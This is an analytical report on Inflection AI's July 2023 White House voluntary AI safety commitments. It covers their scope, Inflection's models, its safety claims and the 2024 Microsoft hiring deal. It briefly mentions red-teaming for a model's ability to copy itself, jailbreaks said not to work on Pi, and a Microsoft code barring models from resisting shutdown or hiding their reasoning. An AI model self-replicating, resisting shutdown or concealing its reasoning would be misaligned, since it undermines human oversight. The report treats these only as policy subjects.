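# Inflection AI and the July 2023 White House Voluntary AI Commitments

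## What Inflection AI signed on 21 July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven American AI companies had made eight voluntary commitments on the safety, security and trustworthiness of their systems. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Inflection was a startup less than two years old, and its first product, a chatbot called Pi, had been on the market for under three months. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes these as the first major commitments by top AI companies to governments. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024, for a total of sixteen.

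Mustafa Suleyman, Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan founded Inflection in early 2022. Suleyman had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, Hoffman had co-founded LinkedIn, and Simonyan, who became Inflection's chief scientist, had been a researcher at DeepMind (Fortune, 2023). They made the company a public benefit corporation. *An Inflection point* (Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan, 2023) explains that such a company must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. Inflection's stated purpose was to use AI to improve human well-being and productivity. Inflection's Pi, short for "personal intelligence", was a companion that users could talk to by text or voice. In June 2023 Inflection AI (2023) announced $1.3 billion in new funding, led by Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt and the chipmaker Nvidia, and said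 it was building a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia processors for a new generation of large models. Microsoft also signed the White House commitments.

The seven names come from a White House fact sheet, reproduced in full by the online AI policy archive AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Inflection had joined the talks late, or at least less visibly than others. In May the White House invited the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to a meeting, but not Inflection's. In July each signatory sent one executive to the Roosevelt Room. Smith (2023), *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023*, reproduces the official guest list, and the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the exact titles. Inflection and Anthropic sent their chief executives, Suleyman and Dario Amodei, while OpenAI and Microsoft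 sent their presidents, Greg Brockman and Brad Smith. Google and Meta sent their heads of global affairs, Kent Walker and Nick Clegg, and Amazon sent Adam Selipsky, who ran its cloud business. President Biden spoke for about five and a half minutes and took no questions. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he called the commitments "real" and "concrete" and said the companies would implement them immediately.

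### The eight commitments

The full text of the commitments is a short White House document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. It lists two commitments under safety, two under security and four under trust.

The most detailed concerns red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully or fail. For every major public release of a new model in scope (a term explained below), the signatories promise thorough red-teaming, with independent experts taking part as well as their own staff. They undertake to give "significant attention" to five areas:

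- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a system making it easier to design or acquire a weapon;
- cyber capabilities, such as finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including control of physical systems;
- the capacity of a model to copy itself;
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

Under the same commitment, the companies also promised to advance research on AI safety, including how systems reach their decisions. The commitment does not make release depend on what the tests find. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, pointed out that the companies had described no formal process for using red-teaming results in deployment decisions. A signatory could find a serious weakness, report it, and still release the model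 without violating the wording of the commitment.

The signatories agree to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Their only firm duty here is to establish or join "a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards, which "can facilitate" the exchange of information. Joining satisfies the wording, whatever a company then shares. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched such a body, the Frontier Model Forum. Ee and O'Brien noted that Amazon, Meta and Inflection were missing from it. Their absence did not breach the commitment, which lets companies choose their forum and sets no date for joining one.

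The third commitment protects model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without having to train it. Signatories promise to treat the unreleased weights of in-scope models as core intellectual property. They will limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. A company may still publish its weights, as Meta had done with some of its advanced models. Ee and O'Brien found nothing in the announcement on how a company should decide whether to do so.

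A bug bounty is a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. The signatories promise either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for systems in scope, or to add AI systems to a bounty programme they already run. The flaws include unsafe model behaviour as well as conventional security holes. The commitment sets no minimum reward and does not require companies to fix the flaws that outsiders report.

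Watermarks and provenance data are signals or records attached to audio or images to show that an AI system made them. Signatories agree to develop these for audio and visual content from their in-scope public systems, along with tools for checking whether a given item came from those systems. The commitment covers only systems that a company introduces after developing its watermark, and it sets no deadline for developing one. It does not cover text, although the fact sheet referred broadly to letting users know when content is AI-generated and Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* listed text among the things companies would label. It also excludes audio or images that people can readily tell from reality or recognise as the work of a company's AI system, and the White House gives "the default voices of AI assistants" as an example. Inflection's product conversed in text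 and in a set of stock voices, so these exclusions remove most of what the commitment might have covered.

Under the public reporting commitment, signatories publish a report for each significant new model release in scope. The report should cover safety evaluations, limitations serious enough to affect appropriate use, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. Wang and colleagues observe that this is the only one of the eight commitments in which companies promised to make information about their conduct public. If a signatory owed no report, outsiders would have little evidence of whether it kept its other commitments.

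The last two commitments are looser. In one, the companies pledge to prioritise research on societal risks and commit "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children. In the other, they agree to support developing frontier AI systems (general-purpose AI at least as capable as the best of its time) to help address problems such as climate change and cancer, and to support education about AI for students, workers and citizens.

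### The scope clause

A clause above the list narrows most of these duties. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only generative models "that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House names no Inflection model among its examples of that frontier, which are OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

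A model is therefore in scope if it is more powerful overall than anything a company had released by July 2023. Three of the eight commitments are not tied to particular models. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, overstates this limit when it says the commitments as a whole would apply only to the next generation of models.

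| Commitment | Main duty limited to models or systems in scope? | What a company with nothing in scope has still promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Yes | To advance AI safety research |
| 2. Information sharing | No | Everything in the commitment |
| 3. Weight security | Yes | Nothing specific |
| 4. Bug bounties | Yes | Nothing specific |
| 5. Watermarking and provenance | Yes | To work with industry and standards bodies on a technical framework |
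| 6. Public reporting | Yes | Nothing specific |
| 7. Research on societal risks | No | Everything in the commitment |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | No | Everything in the commitment |

The five limited commitments contain nearly all the duties an outsider could test. A company whose best model was less powerful than GPT-4 could keep releasing new models without having to red-team them or report on them publicly, so Inflection's obligations depended heavily on how its models compared with its rivals'.

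The narrower reading fits the document better. The limit appears in the sentences that spell out what companies will do, and the scope clause would have little purpose if the headings overrode it. A broader reading is still arguable, because the headings themselves carry no limit (the sixth is simply to report "model or system capabilities") and a strict reader might treat each one as a promise in its own right. The White House also presented the commitments to the public more broadly. The fact sheet says the companies agreed to test "their AI systems before their release", and neither it nor Biden's speech mentions that most of the specific duties applied only to models nobody had yet released.

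The September 2023 signatories agreed to a different clause. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers a model if it is more powerful overall than the "most advanced model" that the same company has produced so far. This differs little from the July wording for a company at the frontier, but a great deal for a company behind it, because each new model that beats the company's own previous best is in scope, however far it lags behind GPT-4.

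The September documents do not indicate that the new wording also bound the first seven companies, so on that evidence Inflection remained bound by the July clause. The text of the commitments names no company and does not mention replacing or amending the July version. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), calls the announcement a "second round", lists what "these eight" companies commit to, and refers to the July signatories only as having made commitments earlier. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified the scope" when it announced the new signatories, which could suggest a change for everyone, and they use the September wording to explain why they scored all sixteen companies on their flagship models. The September version was less strict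 in some respects. It limited the five red-teaming areas to those relevant to a model's capabilities and use, and it made red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy law and contractual obligations.

### Enforcement and duration

The July document sets no deadlines, does not require companies to report progress to the government, and provides for no monitor or penalty. When Axios asked about follow-up, the White House could not say when companies would report on themselves or when anyone else would check on them. In Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, promised to use "every lever" of the federal government to enforce the commitments. In another interview the same day, Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), he said legislation was needed to create the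 authority to hold companies accountable. The second statement more accurately describes what the White House could do at the time.

Davis Wright Tremaine saw one indirect route to enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has treated broken public promises as such in the past. But the agency would need to show that a company had failed to do what it promised. This is hard when the promise is to "work toward" a goal, and harder when the promise applies only to models the company may never build.

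The commitments also have no fixed end date. The companies intend them to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but the document doesn't say who decides when that has happened. Wang and colleagues note that the commitments remained in place after the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI. Some overlapping regulation now exists. For example, Anthropic's published framework for complying with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, covers risk assessment and the protection of model weights. But a state law of that kind probably doesn't cover "substantially the same issues" as all eight commitments, which extend to watermarking, bias and cancer research.

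Critics immediately objected that the commitments were voluntary. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech" and called on Congress and regulators to set enforceable rules. James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said in its *Statement on White House Commitment to Managing the Risks* (2023) that history suggested many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" after a voluntary pledge.

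The White House had already conceded much of this. Its introduction to the commitments calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and says that managing the risks of AI will take new laws and oversight. This largely answers Fitzgerald, who wanted the same thing, but not Steyer, who complained about what companies do while no law compels them. Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, warned that American legislation might take a long time and urged the companies to adopt target dates, interim reports, independent audits and agreed consequences for failure in the meantime. The July text required none of these, so evidence of what Inflection did would have to come mainly from what the company chose to publish.

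## What Inflection and Mustafa Suleyman said they would do

Inflection AI published its own account of the commitments on the day it made them, in a blog post titled *The precautionary principle* (2023). The post has no byline, so its words are the company's and not necessarily Suleyman's. Inflection warned that AI might surpass people at every mental task within a decade, and argued that developers had to keep such systems under "meaningful human control". It complained that work on AI safety had got stuck in meetings, journals, op-eds and Twitter threads, and called the commitments "a small but positive first step".

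The precautionary principle usually means acting against a serious possible harm without waiting for proof. Inflection did not say what the principle would stop it from doing. It promised a precautionary approach to "the very largest AI models", which is close to the White House's own limit on scope, but then described three of the commitments in terms of its existing products.

Under the heading "Challenge and red-team everything", Inflection wrote that its safety team tested its models continuously and worked with outside experts. It did not limit this statement to models in scope, as the White House text does. Inflection was also firmer on information sharing, writing that it "will share" key findings about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, where the commitment was only to "work toward" doing so. It offered less on public reporting. The commitment calls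 for a report on each significant release in scope, but Inflection pointed to a list of known limitations that it already kept online and a forthcoming paper on the safety of its systems. It linked to the full list of commitments for everything else, including weight security, bug bounties and watermarking.

The first two statements matter because they apply to Inflection whether or not any of its models was in scope. But they are hard to test because the company gave no red-teaming results and did not say which findings it would share or when.

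Inflection also went beyond the White House text by calling for a law to ban "the use of AIs and chatbots around the ballot box". It said work on this had to start before the 2024 US election. It hoped the voluntary measures would eventually lead to comprehensive regulation.

### Suleyman's statements as Inflection's chief executive

In an interview with the Associated Press straight after the White House meeting, Suleyman called it "a pretty significant commitment" to have testers try to break Inflection's models and then to share their methods with rival developers (O'Brien and Miller, 2023, *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards*). Neither the White House text nor the company's post mentions sharing testing methods. Outsiders could not easily check whether methods were shared, because any sharing would have been between competitors.

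Suleyman was already asking governments for more than the White House had obtained. Zach Stein-Perlman collected some of his tweets in a reply to *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI Safety?* (Leong, 2023), an August forum post. In them, Suleyman called strict licensing inevitable and proposed "Scale & Capabilities Audits" of the largest training runs. That month Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer also published an essay on AI governance in *Foreign Affairs*. One of the essay's five principles, according to GZERO Media's *Making rules for AI … before it's too late*, was that rules must be comprehensive, because a single bad actor could create a universal threat. The White House commitments did not meet this principle, since they were voluntary and covered only seven companies.

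In a *Financial Times* interview published on 1 September 2023, Suleyman proposed making the commitments a condition of buying Nvidia's chips, which developers need to train large models. *U.S. should use Nvidia’s powerful chips as a ‘chokepoint’* (Gordon, 2023) quotes him as saying that the US should require every buyer to sign "at least the voluntary commitments", and more likely "more than that". He rated the odds of US legislation as "very low". Because of the scope clause, signing would have required little of buyers behind the frontier, so most of the restrictions on them would have had to come from the additional requirements, which he did not specify.

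The same day the careers charity 80,000 Hours released a podcast episode in which its interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked Suleyman which of the commitments should become law. Suleyman said that some of them should, and named three measures:

- audits of the size of each company's latest model;
- a framework for harmful capabilities, such as coaching people to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons;
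- a ban on using models for electioneering.

Only the framework for harmful capabilities has a clear counterpart in the commitments, which include red-teaming for weapons risks. Suleyman left information sharing off the list because making it a legal duty would be "a bit complicated", although six weeks earlier he had singled it out as significant. He preferred a culture in which companies told each other about security flaws and kept them confidential for about 60 days before they became public.

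Suleyman also told 80,000 Hours that he leaned towards having outside security-testing firms test models, an idea he had discussed with Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency. He had supported giving academics access, but worried that they would later take what they had learned to a competitor. He argued that professional testing firms have a commercial reason to keep secrets and could still say publicly whether a company met a given standard.

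Suleyman was more definite about Inflection itself, saying that the company was not working on models that act autonomously or improve themselves and that he would step back from such capabilities when that became necessary. He also claimed that none of the known "jailbreaks", prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, worked on Pi. He attributed this to heavy fine-tuning and a deliberately narrow product that did not write code and that other developers could not build on. But he acknowledged that Inflection, which then had about 40 staff, had published nothing on its methods for getting models to behave as intended (alignment). He invited listeners to try to break Pi themselves, but they had no test results to examine.

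Wiblin challenged Suleyman for calling in his new book for ways of slowing down and buying time while his company was building one of the world's largest supercomputers and expected to train models up to 100 times larger than the current frontier within 18 months. Suleyman replied that models of that size were not dangerous in themselves. He thought the main threat was the spread of powerful tools to many people, and that others would build the models whether or not Inflection took part. He added that being "at the table" for the White House commitments let the company push ethics and safety to the front of the discussion.

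The point about inevitability is weak on its own, since any developer could use it to excuse almost anything, so Suleyman's case depends on Inflection having had some influence by taking part. He cited the signing as an example but did not say what the company had changed in the text of the commitments or in anyone else's conduct.

Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* came out on 5 September 2023 and is about "containment", by which he means keeping powerful technologies under human control. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, on his website, he writes that containment looks impossible yet must be possible, and that the key seems to be "deft regulation" at national and international level. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), published the day after the book, he cited aviation, with its strict licensing, as a model for AI.

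Suleyman told Axios that he would rather act too early and slow some innovation than delay regulation. He also saw no "real harm at this stage", and said AI companies would welcome government in once their models were 100 times larger than the frontier models of the time. Inflection might have reached that size by about March 2025, on the timetable he had just given 80,000 Hours. The precaution he described did not require Inflection to hold back from training larger models before then.

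### The October 2023 safety policy

Inflection's closest equivalent to a progress report came three months after the signing, in response to a request from the British government. Before hosting an AI safety summit in November 2023, the UK asked leading companies to set out their policies in nine areas, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (So8res, 2023) lists the seven companies the UK asked. They were the July signatories, with DeepMind in place of its parent company, Google.

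Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety (Inflection)* (2023), dated 30 October, is organised under the British headings rather than by White House commitment. It refers to the White House commitments in its passages on red-teaming, bug bounties and research into societal risks. All of it is the company's own description of its work.

Inflection's strongest claim was that a model could not launch if it failed the company's internal evaluations. It wrote that its safety team did not answer to any product or technical team and could make decisions that forced the company to delay a launch or scrap a feature. These arrangements were, at least in outline, the link between testing and release that Ee and O'Brien had found missing in July. The standards Inflection mentioned covered harmful information, hateful or discriminatory conduct and explicit content, among others. It did not publish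 the standards or give an example of a launch the team had stopped.

Inflection said it had used outside testers as well as its own staff. It said mental health professionals had helped check how its models handled sensitive conversations. It also said it had made an effort to investigate whether its models posed a biosecurity risk, one of the areas named in the red-teaming commitment, but it did not report what it found.

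Inflection AI listed internal restrictions on access to data and code, and technical safeguards against unauthorised access. It did not mention the insider-threat programme that the commitment on model weights requires for models in scope. This is only weak evidence that it had none, because the company said it was not disclosing some measures for security reasons.

The bug bounty is the clearest example of something new. Inflection said that since July it had started a closed pilot, inviting security researchers to report both conventional security holes and weaknesses in the model, such as new ways of manipulating it with prompts. It wrote that the pilot was already helping its safety team fix problems faster. This is slightly at odds with Suleyman's claim in September that no jailbreak worked on Pi, although the company did not say what kinds of problems the researchers had found. On watermarking,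 Inflection had got as far as talking to "peers and others" about common standards, with particular attention to sexual imagery of children.

The company also described work that the specific July commitments did not directly call for. It said its lawyers and chief executive reviewed all training data, and its safety team monitored suspicious activity around the clock, with automatic "tripwires" that alerted on-call staff.

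On what appears to be the same day, the company endorsed a code of conduct from the G7 group of large democracies for developers of advanced AI. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* is undated, but it welcomes "today" the executive order on AI that Biden signed on 30 October. Inflection wrote that the code built on the White House commitments and would extend them beyond the United States. It listed the code's eleven actions and said it supported them all.

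Some of these go further than the July text. The G7 code calls for public reporting on "advanced AI systems", without the White House's scope clause. It also calls for protecting personal data and intellectual property in the material used to build AI. O'Brien and Miller had noted that the July pledge omitted copyright concerns. Supporting a code is a weaker commitment than promising to follow it, but Inflection also wrote that the code "commits us" to upholding the highest standards.

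### What Inflection planned to do next

The October policy announced several pieces of work that Inflection had not finished. Four of them were specific enough for outsiders to look for.

| Planned work | Timing Inflection gave | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Wider red-teaming on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Expansion "now underway" | Not established |
| Bug bounty open to the public | By the end of 2023 | A search found none |
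| Technical safety paper | "Forthcoming" in July 2023, "next milestone" in October | None found on Inflection's safety pages |
| Research on AI companionship | As 2024 began | Not established |

The safety paper is the most telling of the four because Inflection announced it twice. In July, it was the main thing Inflection offered for public reporting, apart from a list of limitations. By October, Inflection could still cite only that list, a plain-language website about its approach to safety, and a June technical memo on how its first model, Inflection-1, performed on benchmarks. The memo was no substitute for the safety paper because it predated the commitments and dealt with capability.

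The companionship research was to examine the benefits and risks of an AI that keeps someone company for years or even decades. It bore directly on Pi, and Inflection presented it as part of its work on the commitment to study societal risks. Axios' *AI+* (2024) reported in August that Inflection was limiting free use of Pi and turning to business customers, after Suleyman and other employees left for Microsoft. This shift might explain a delay or cancellation of the research, but it does not show that either happened.

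Inflection AI's *Transparency & Content Moderation Policy*, last updated on 22 December 2025, describes automated detection of harmful content, human review of material that users flag, and an appeals process. It mentions neither a bug bounty nor any red-teaming results, but a page about moderation would not necessarily cover them, so the omission is weak evidence that they don't exist.

The position on elections lasted longer. The moderation page lists elections among the areas for which Pi has safety protocols, and Inflection AI tells users on a help page that Pi will not assist with political campaigning. This restriction is narrower than the one Suleyman proposed in 2023, when he said people should not even be able to ask Pi to explain the difference between two candidates.

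### Suleyman's statements at Microsoft

Suleyman has been chief executive of Microsoft AI since March 2024, so his statements since then are evidence of his own views and Microsoft's policy, and do not bind Inflection.

In November 2025, when Suleyman launched a "superintelligence" team at Microsoft, Fortune (2025) asked him about David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, who favoured faster development and less regulation. Suleyman answered that Sacks was "totally right, we should accelerate". The same day, Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, quoted him as saying that accelerating "at all costs" would be a "crazy suicide mission". The two remarks are compatible, but his emphasis had shifted since 2023, when he told Axios that he would accept slower innovation in exchange for early regulation. In December 2025, he promised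 in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) that Microsoft would not continue developing a system that could "run away from us".

By September 2026 Suleyman was again arguing for common rules. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reported his view that it was time for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety, which would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models were. This resembles the capability audits he proposed in 2023. Microsoft meanwhile published another voluntary document, a draft code of conduct for its own models. The code bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026).

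Suleyman did not present such codes as a replacement for law. Gao's *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing* (2026) reported him saying that people should not automatically think badly of regulation. He was speaking just after President Trump had promised not to hinder the industry in any way. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*微软AI负责人：不应以中国AI进展为由反对监管*, 2026), citing Bloomberg, added that he saw regulation as a way to build shared standards and rejected competition with China as an excuse for neglecting safety. His most recent statement came in an Axios interview. *Microsoft executives draw a red line on how much control AI* (The News International, 1 December 2026) reported him saying that if developers cannot align a model, they "should not build it".

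## Whether the commitments covered Inflection's models, and what changed in March 2024

By Inflection AI's own account, none of the models it announced under Mustafa Suleyman was more powerful overall than GPT-4. The July 2023 scope clause therefore excluded them all, and the main duties in five of the eight commitments never applied to them. Inflection's repeated concession that GPT-4 was ahead is good evidence, because companies tend to overstate how good their own models are.

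### Inflection's models against the frontier

Inflection-1, the first of these models, came out on 22 June 2023, a month before the signing. In a technical memo, *Inflection-1* (2023), Inflection AI ranked the model behind GPT-4 and the largest version of Google's PaLM 2. It scored 72.7% on MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, against 86.4% for GPT-4. The gap was wider on a set of grade-school maths problems, at 62.9% against 92.0%. Inflection wrote that it built safety into Pi at a later stage, which it would describe in a separate memo. This looks like an early promise of the safety paper it announced again in July and October.

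Inflection-2 came closer to the frontier. In *Inflection-2* (2023), posted on 22 November, Inflection AI said it had finished training "the second most capable LLM in the world". It reported that the model beat PaLM 2 on most standard benchmarks and Claude 2 on MMLU. But it ranked Inflection-2 below GPT-4, so the commitments did not cover the model.

In the post's paragraph on safety, Inflection says that its safety team rigorously evaluated its models, but it gives no results. Inflection also claimed to have been "the first to sign up" to the White House commitments. The White House announced all seven companies together, and its fact sheet doesn't give the order in which they signed.

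On 7 March 2024, Inflection AI launched Inflection-2.5 and put it straight into Pi. *Inflection-2.5* (Inflection AI, 2024) reports that the model achieved more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training computation. In *8th March 2024*, the developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that he had not known GPT-4's training computation was public, so the 40% figure may rest on an estimate. He added that if Inflection's claims held up, its model was in the same class as GPT-4, along with Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral Large. Being in that class was not enough for a model to be covered by the commitments. On safety, Inflection offered only a phrase about Pi's "extraordinary safety standards".

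Inflection released its next generation, Inflection 3.0, on 7 October 2024 under a new chief executive, Sean White. In *Introducing Inflection for Enterprise*, White (2024) presented it as a system that businesses could run on their own hardware. He compared its price and speed on Intel chips with rival offerings, but did not compare its abilities with GPT-4's. He promised customers that their data would be secure and did not discuss testing the model for harmful behaviour.

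The same October 2024 launch let outside developers pay to build on Inflection's model. In September 2023 Suleyman had said that Pi resisted jailbreaks partly because nobody else could build on it and it did not write code. Inflection was already advertising Pi's improved coding by March 2024. With both limits gone, new evidence of safety testing mattered more than it had in 2023.

| Model | Announced | Inflection's comparison with GPT-4 | In scope under the July wording? | In scope if the September wording applied? |
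|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-1 | 22 June 2023 | 72.7% against 86.4% on MMLU | No | No, it predates the signing |
| Inflection-2 | 22 November 2023 | Second to GPT-4 | No | Yes |
| Inflection-2.5 | 7 March 2024 | Over 94% of average performance | No | Yes |
| Inflection 3.0 | 7 October 2024 | None in the launch post | Not established | Yes, if stronger than Inflection-2.5 |

The White House did not say how to measure whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another. The word "overall" makes it hard to argue that the commitments cover a model because of one strength, even though Inflection might have argued that Pi led the field in emotional intelligence, its main selling point. Inflection's own figures put Pi below GPT-4 in both general ability and training computation.

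Whether the commitments cover Inflection 3.0 and later models depends partly on what "current" means in "current industry frontier". The White House explained the phrase by listing models already on the market in July 2023, which suggests a fixed standard. Under that reading, a company could easily release a model by late 2026 that beats the GPT-4 of 2023 but is far behind its rivals' models, and it would then be committed to red-teaming the model and publishing a report on it. If the frontier moves with the industry, Inflection has probably never had a model in scope. The fixed reading fits the text better, but it has the odd result that the commitments could begin to apply to Inflection's models only after the company had stopped competing at the frontier.

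### What the scope clause excused

The difference between the July and September wordings matters most for Inflection-2.5. Under the September wording, which covers any model stronger than the company's previous best, Inflection would have had to publish a safety report. The launch post has pages of benchmark scores but no safety results, and the missing safety paper could not supply them. Inflection did not break its commitment under the July wording by leaving these results out.

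Inflection did not present itself as exempt from the White House commitments. In its October 2023 policy, it referred to them when describing red-teaming and a bug bounty pilot. In a November post, it cited them when explaining the care it took over training very large models, but did not add that they required nothing specific of Inflection-2. The company deserves credit for doing more than the commitments required, but a customer reading the November post could reasonably have concluded that they governed Inflection-2.

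Pi's voices would probably have been exempt from the watermarking commitment even if its models had been in scope, because the White House excluded recognisable AI voices. Users could choose among several voices, so not every one was a default, but anyone who had opened the app to talk to Pi knew that an AI was speaking. The exclusion would be harder to defend for a voice that imitated a particular person.

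### The Microsoft deal

On 19 March 2024, twelve days after the launch of Inflection-2.5, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and several of their colleagues. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated whether this amounted to a merger. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) is the most detailed public account of the deal, although the published version omits the sums and the number of staff. It describes five parts:

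- Microsoft made job offers to Inflection's employees, and almost all of the team moved.
- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property.
- Inflection and its shareholders, also for a payment, gave up any legal claims over the hiring.
- Microsoft enlarged an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on its use.
- Microsoft agreed to lend Inflection some of its own former staff for technical support during a transition period.

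SiliconANGLE's *Inflection AI partners with Intel on new LLM appliance* (2024) puts the transaction's reported value at $650 million. Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters, though the CMA did not rely on this for its conclusion.

Microsoft told the CMA that it had merely recruited individuals. It said that Inflection still owned all its products and intellectual property and could license them to anyone, and that Pi, its users and their data had not moved. White later gave a similar account in Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025), saying that Microsoft "had to make a copy" of the code but got no user information, and that "there was no acquisition".

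The CMA instead saw the team as the core of the business, because a model or chatbot soon becomes obsolete without people who know how to develop it. It reasoned that hiring the team could therefore count as acquiring part of the business, even if nothing else changed hands. In September 2024, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had "substantively acquired" Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots, and that the deal was a merger under UK law. It nevertheless cleared the deal because Inflection was too small a competitor. In February 2024, Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by UK web visits, with a share of no more than 5%.

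Inflection kept the product, but most of the people who knew how to make it went to Microsoft. As the transition agreement shows, Inflection's new employees needed help from their predecessors, who by then worked for Microsoft.

### Who inherited the promise

The White House text has no provision for mergers, successors or the loss of a signatory's staff. Formally, the commitments stayed with Inflection, which still existed, owned Pi and had a chief executive who could be asked about them. White insists that Inflection is independent and that nobody acquired it, which makes it harder for the company to argue that its earlier commitments belong to someone else.

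The CMA's reasoning suggests a different answer. UK merger law defines an enterprise by its activities, not by the legal entity that carries them out, and the CMA found that the team had continued Inflection's consumer AI work inside Microsoft. A pledge about how to test and protect models is most useful where people are building them, which by this logic was now Microsoft. This is only an analogy, because merger law doesn't transfer voluntary pledges, but it explains why a purely formal answer is unsatisfying.

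The staff's move to Microsoft probably made little difference to the eight commitments. Microsoft had signed the same text in July 2023, so the commitments already applied to any model in scope that the former Inflection staff built there.

Microsoft's commitments did not cover Inflection's plans to publish a safety paper, open its bug bounty to the public and study the effects of long-term AI companionship. Those plans remained Inflection's, but many of the people who would have carried them out had left. Their departures may explain why some of the work never appeared, but they can't excuse all of it, because Inflection's deadline for the public bug bounty was the end of 2023, more than two months before they left.

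The departures are also relevant to the commitment to empower trust and safety teams, which applied to Inflection however powerful its models were. Inflection's October 2023 policy relied heavily on a safety team that could delay a launch. The CMA's published decision does not show how many members of that team went to Microsoft, but almost all of Inflection's staff had left, so it probably had to rebuild much of the team. White did not mention a safety team when he launched Inflection 3.0.

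### Inflection under new management

White does not mention the White House commitments in his October 2024 launch post or in the Tech Brew interview. He came closest in the interview, when he called Inflection "one of the seven companies" leading the development of frontier models. That matches the number of July 2023 signatories, but he did not explain it. Asked about the company's status as a public benefit corporation, he said it gave people a way to ask "Why should we trust you?" but did not cite the commitments as part of the answer. In a later release, Inflection AI said it had been "refounded" under White in March 2024, which suggests a break with the old company more than continuity with its promises.

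In May 2024, two months after White took over, Inflection made another set of voluntary promises by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025, explaining at what level they would consider severe risks from their models intolerable and how they would keep risks below it. It is not clear whether Inflection published one. By signing, White's team showed it was willing to make public promises about frontier AI in the company's name, which makes it harder to treat the 2023 commitments as Suleyman's alone.

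By then Inflection was moving away from frontier AI development. Under Suleyman, it had recruited staff by inviting them to help it scale up a hundredfold. In Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024), White said that the August 2024 cap on free use of Pi could meaningfully reduce the company's use of processors. He told Tech Brew in March 2025 that Inflection would not join the race to build systems with 500,000 or a million processors, and that pursuing human-level general AI was "a distraction for us". But he said Inflection was still producing models larger than its previous ones.

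The position in late 2026 is less certain. On 21 July 2026, Inflection AI (2026) launched a research arm, Inflection AI Labs, and Pi Journeys, a service to help people through changes such as becoming a parent or a carer. It said Pi now ran on "custom fine-tuned models", meaning existing models that it had trained further, but did not say who had built the originals. Its Labs page, *Shaping the future of Personal Intelligence*, refers to "our proprietary foundation models" and to distillation, or training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Inflection AI therefore still has large models of its own, but neither page establishes that it is training new ones.

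The July announcement does not mention the White House commitments either. In it, Inflection promises further research papers, starting with a survey of how consumers use AI and what they want from it. The findings Inflection chose to announce are about habits and preferences, such as that the average user uses two AI tools a day. They do not address the risks of AI companionship, which Inflection said in 2023 it would study.

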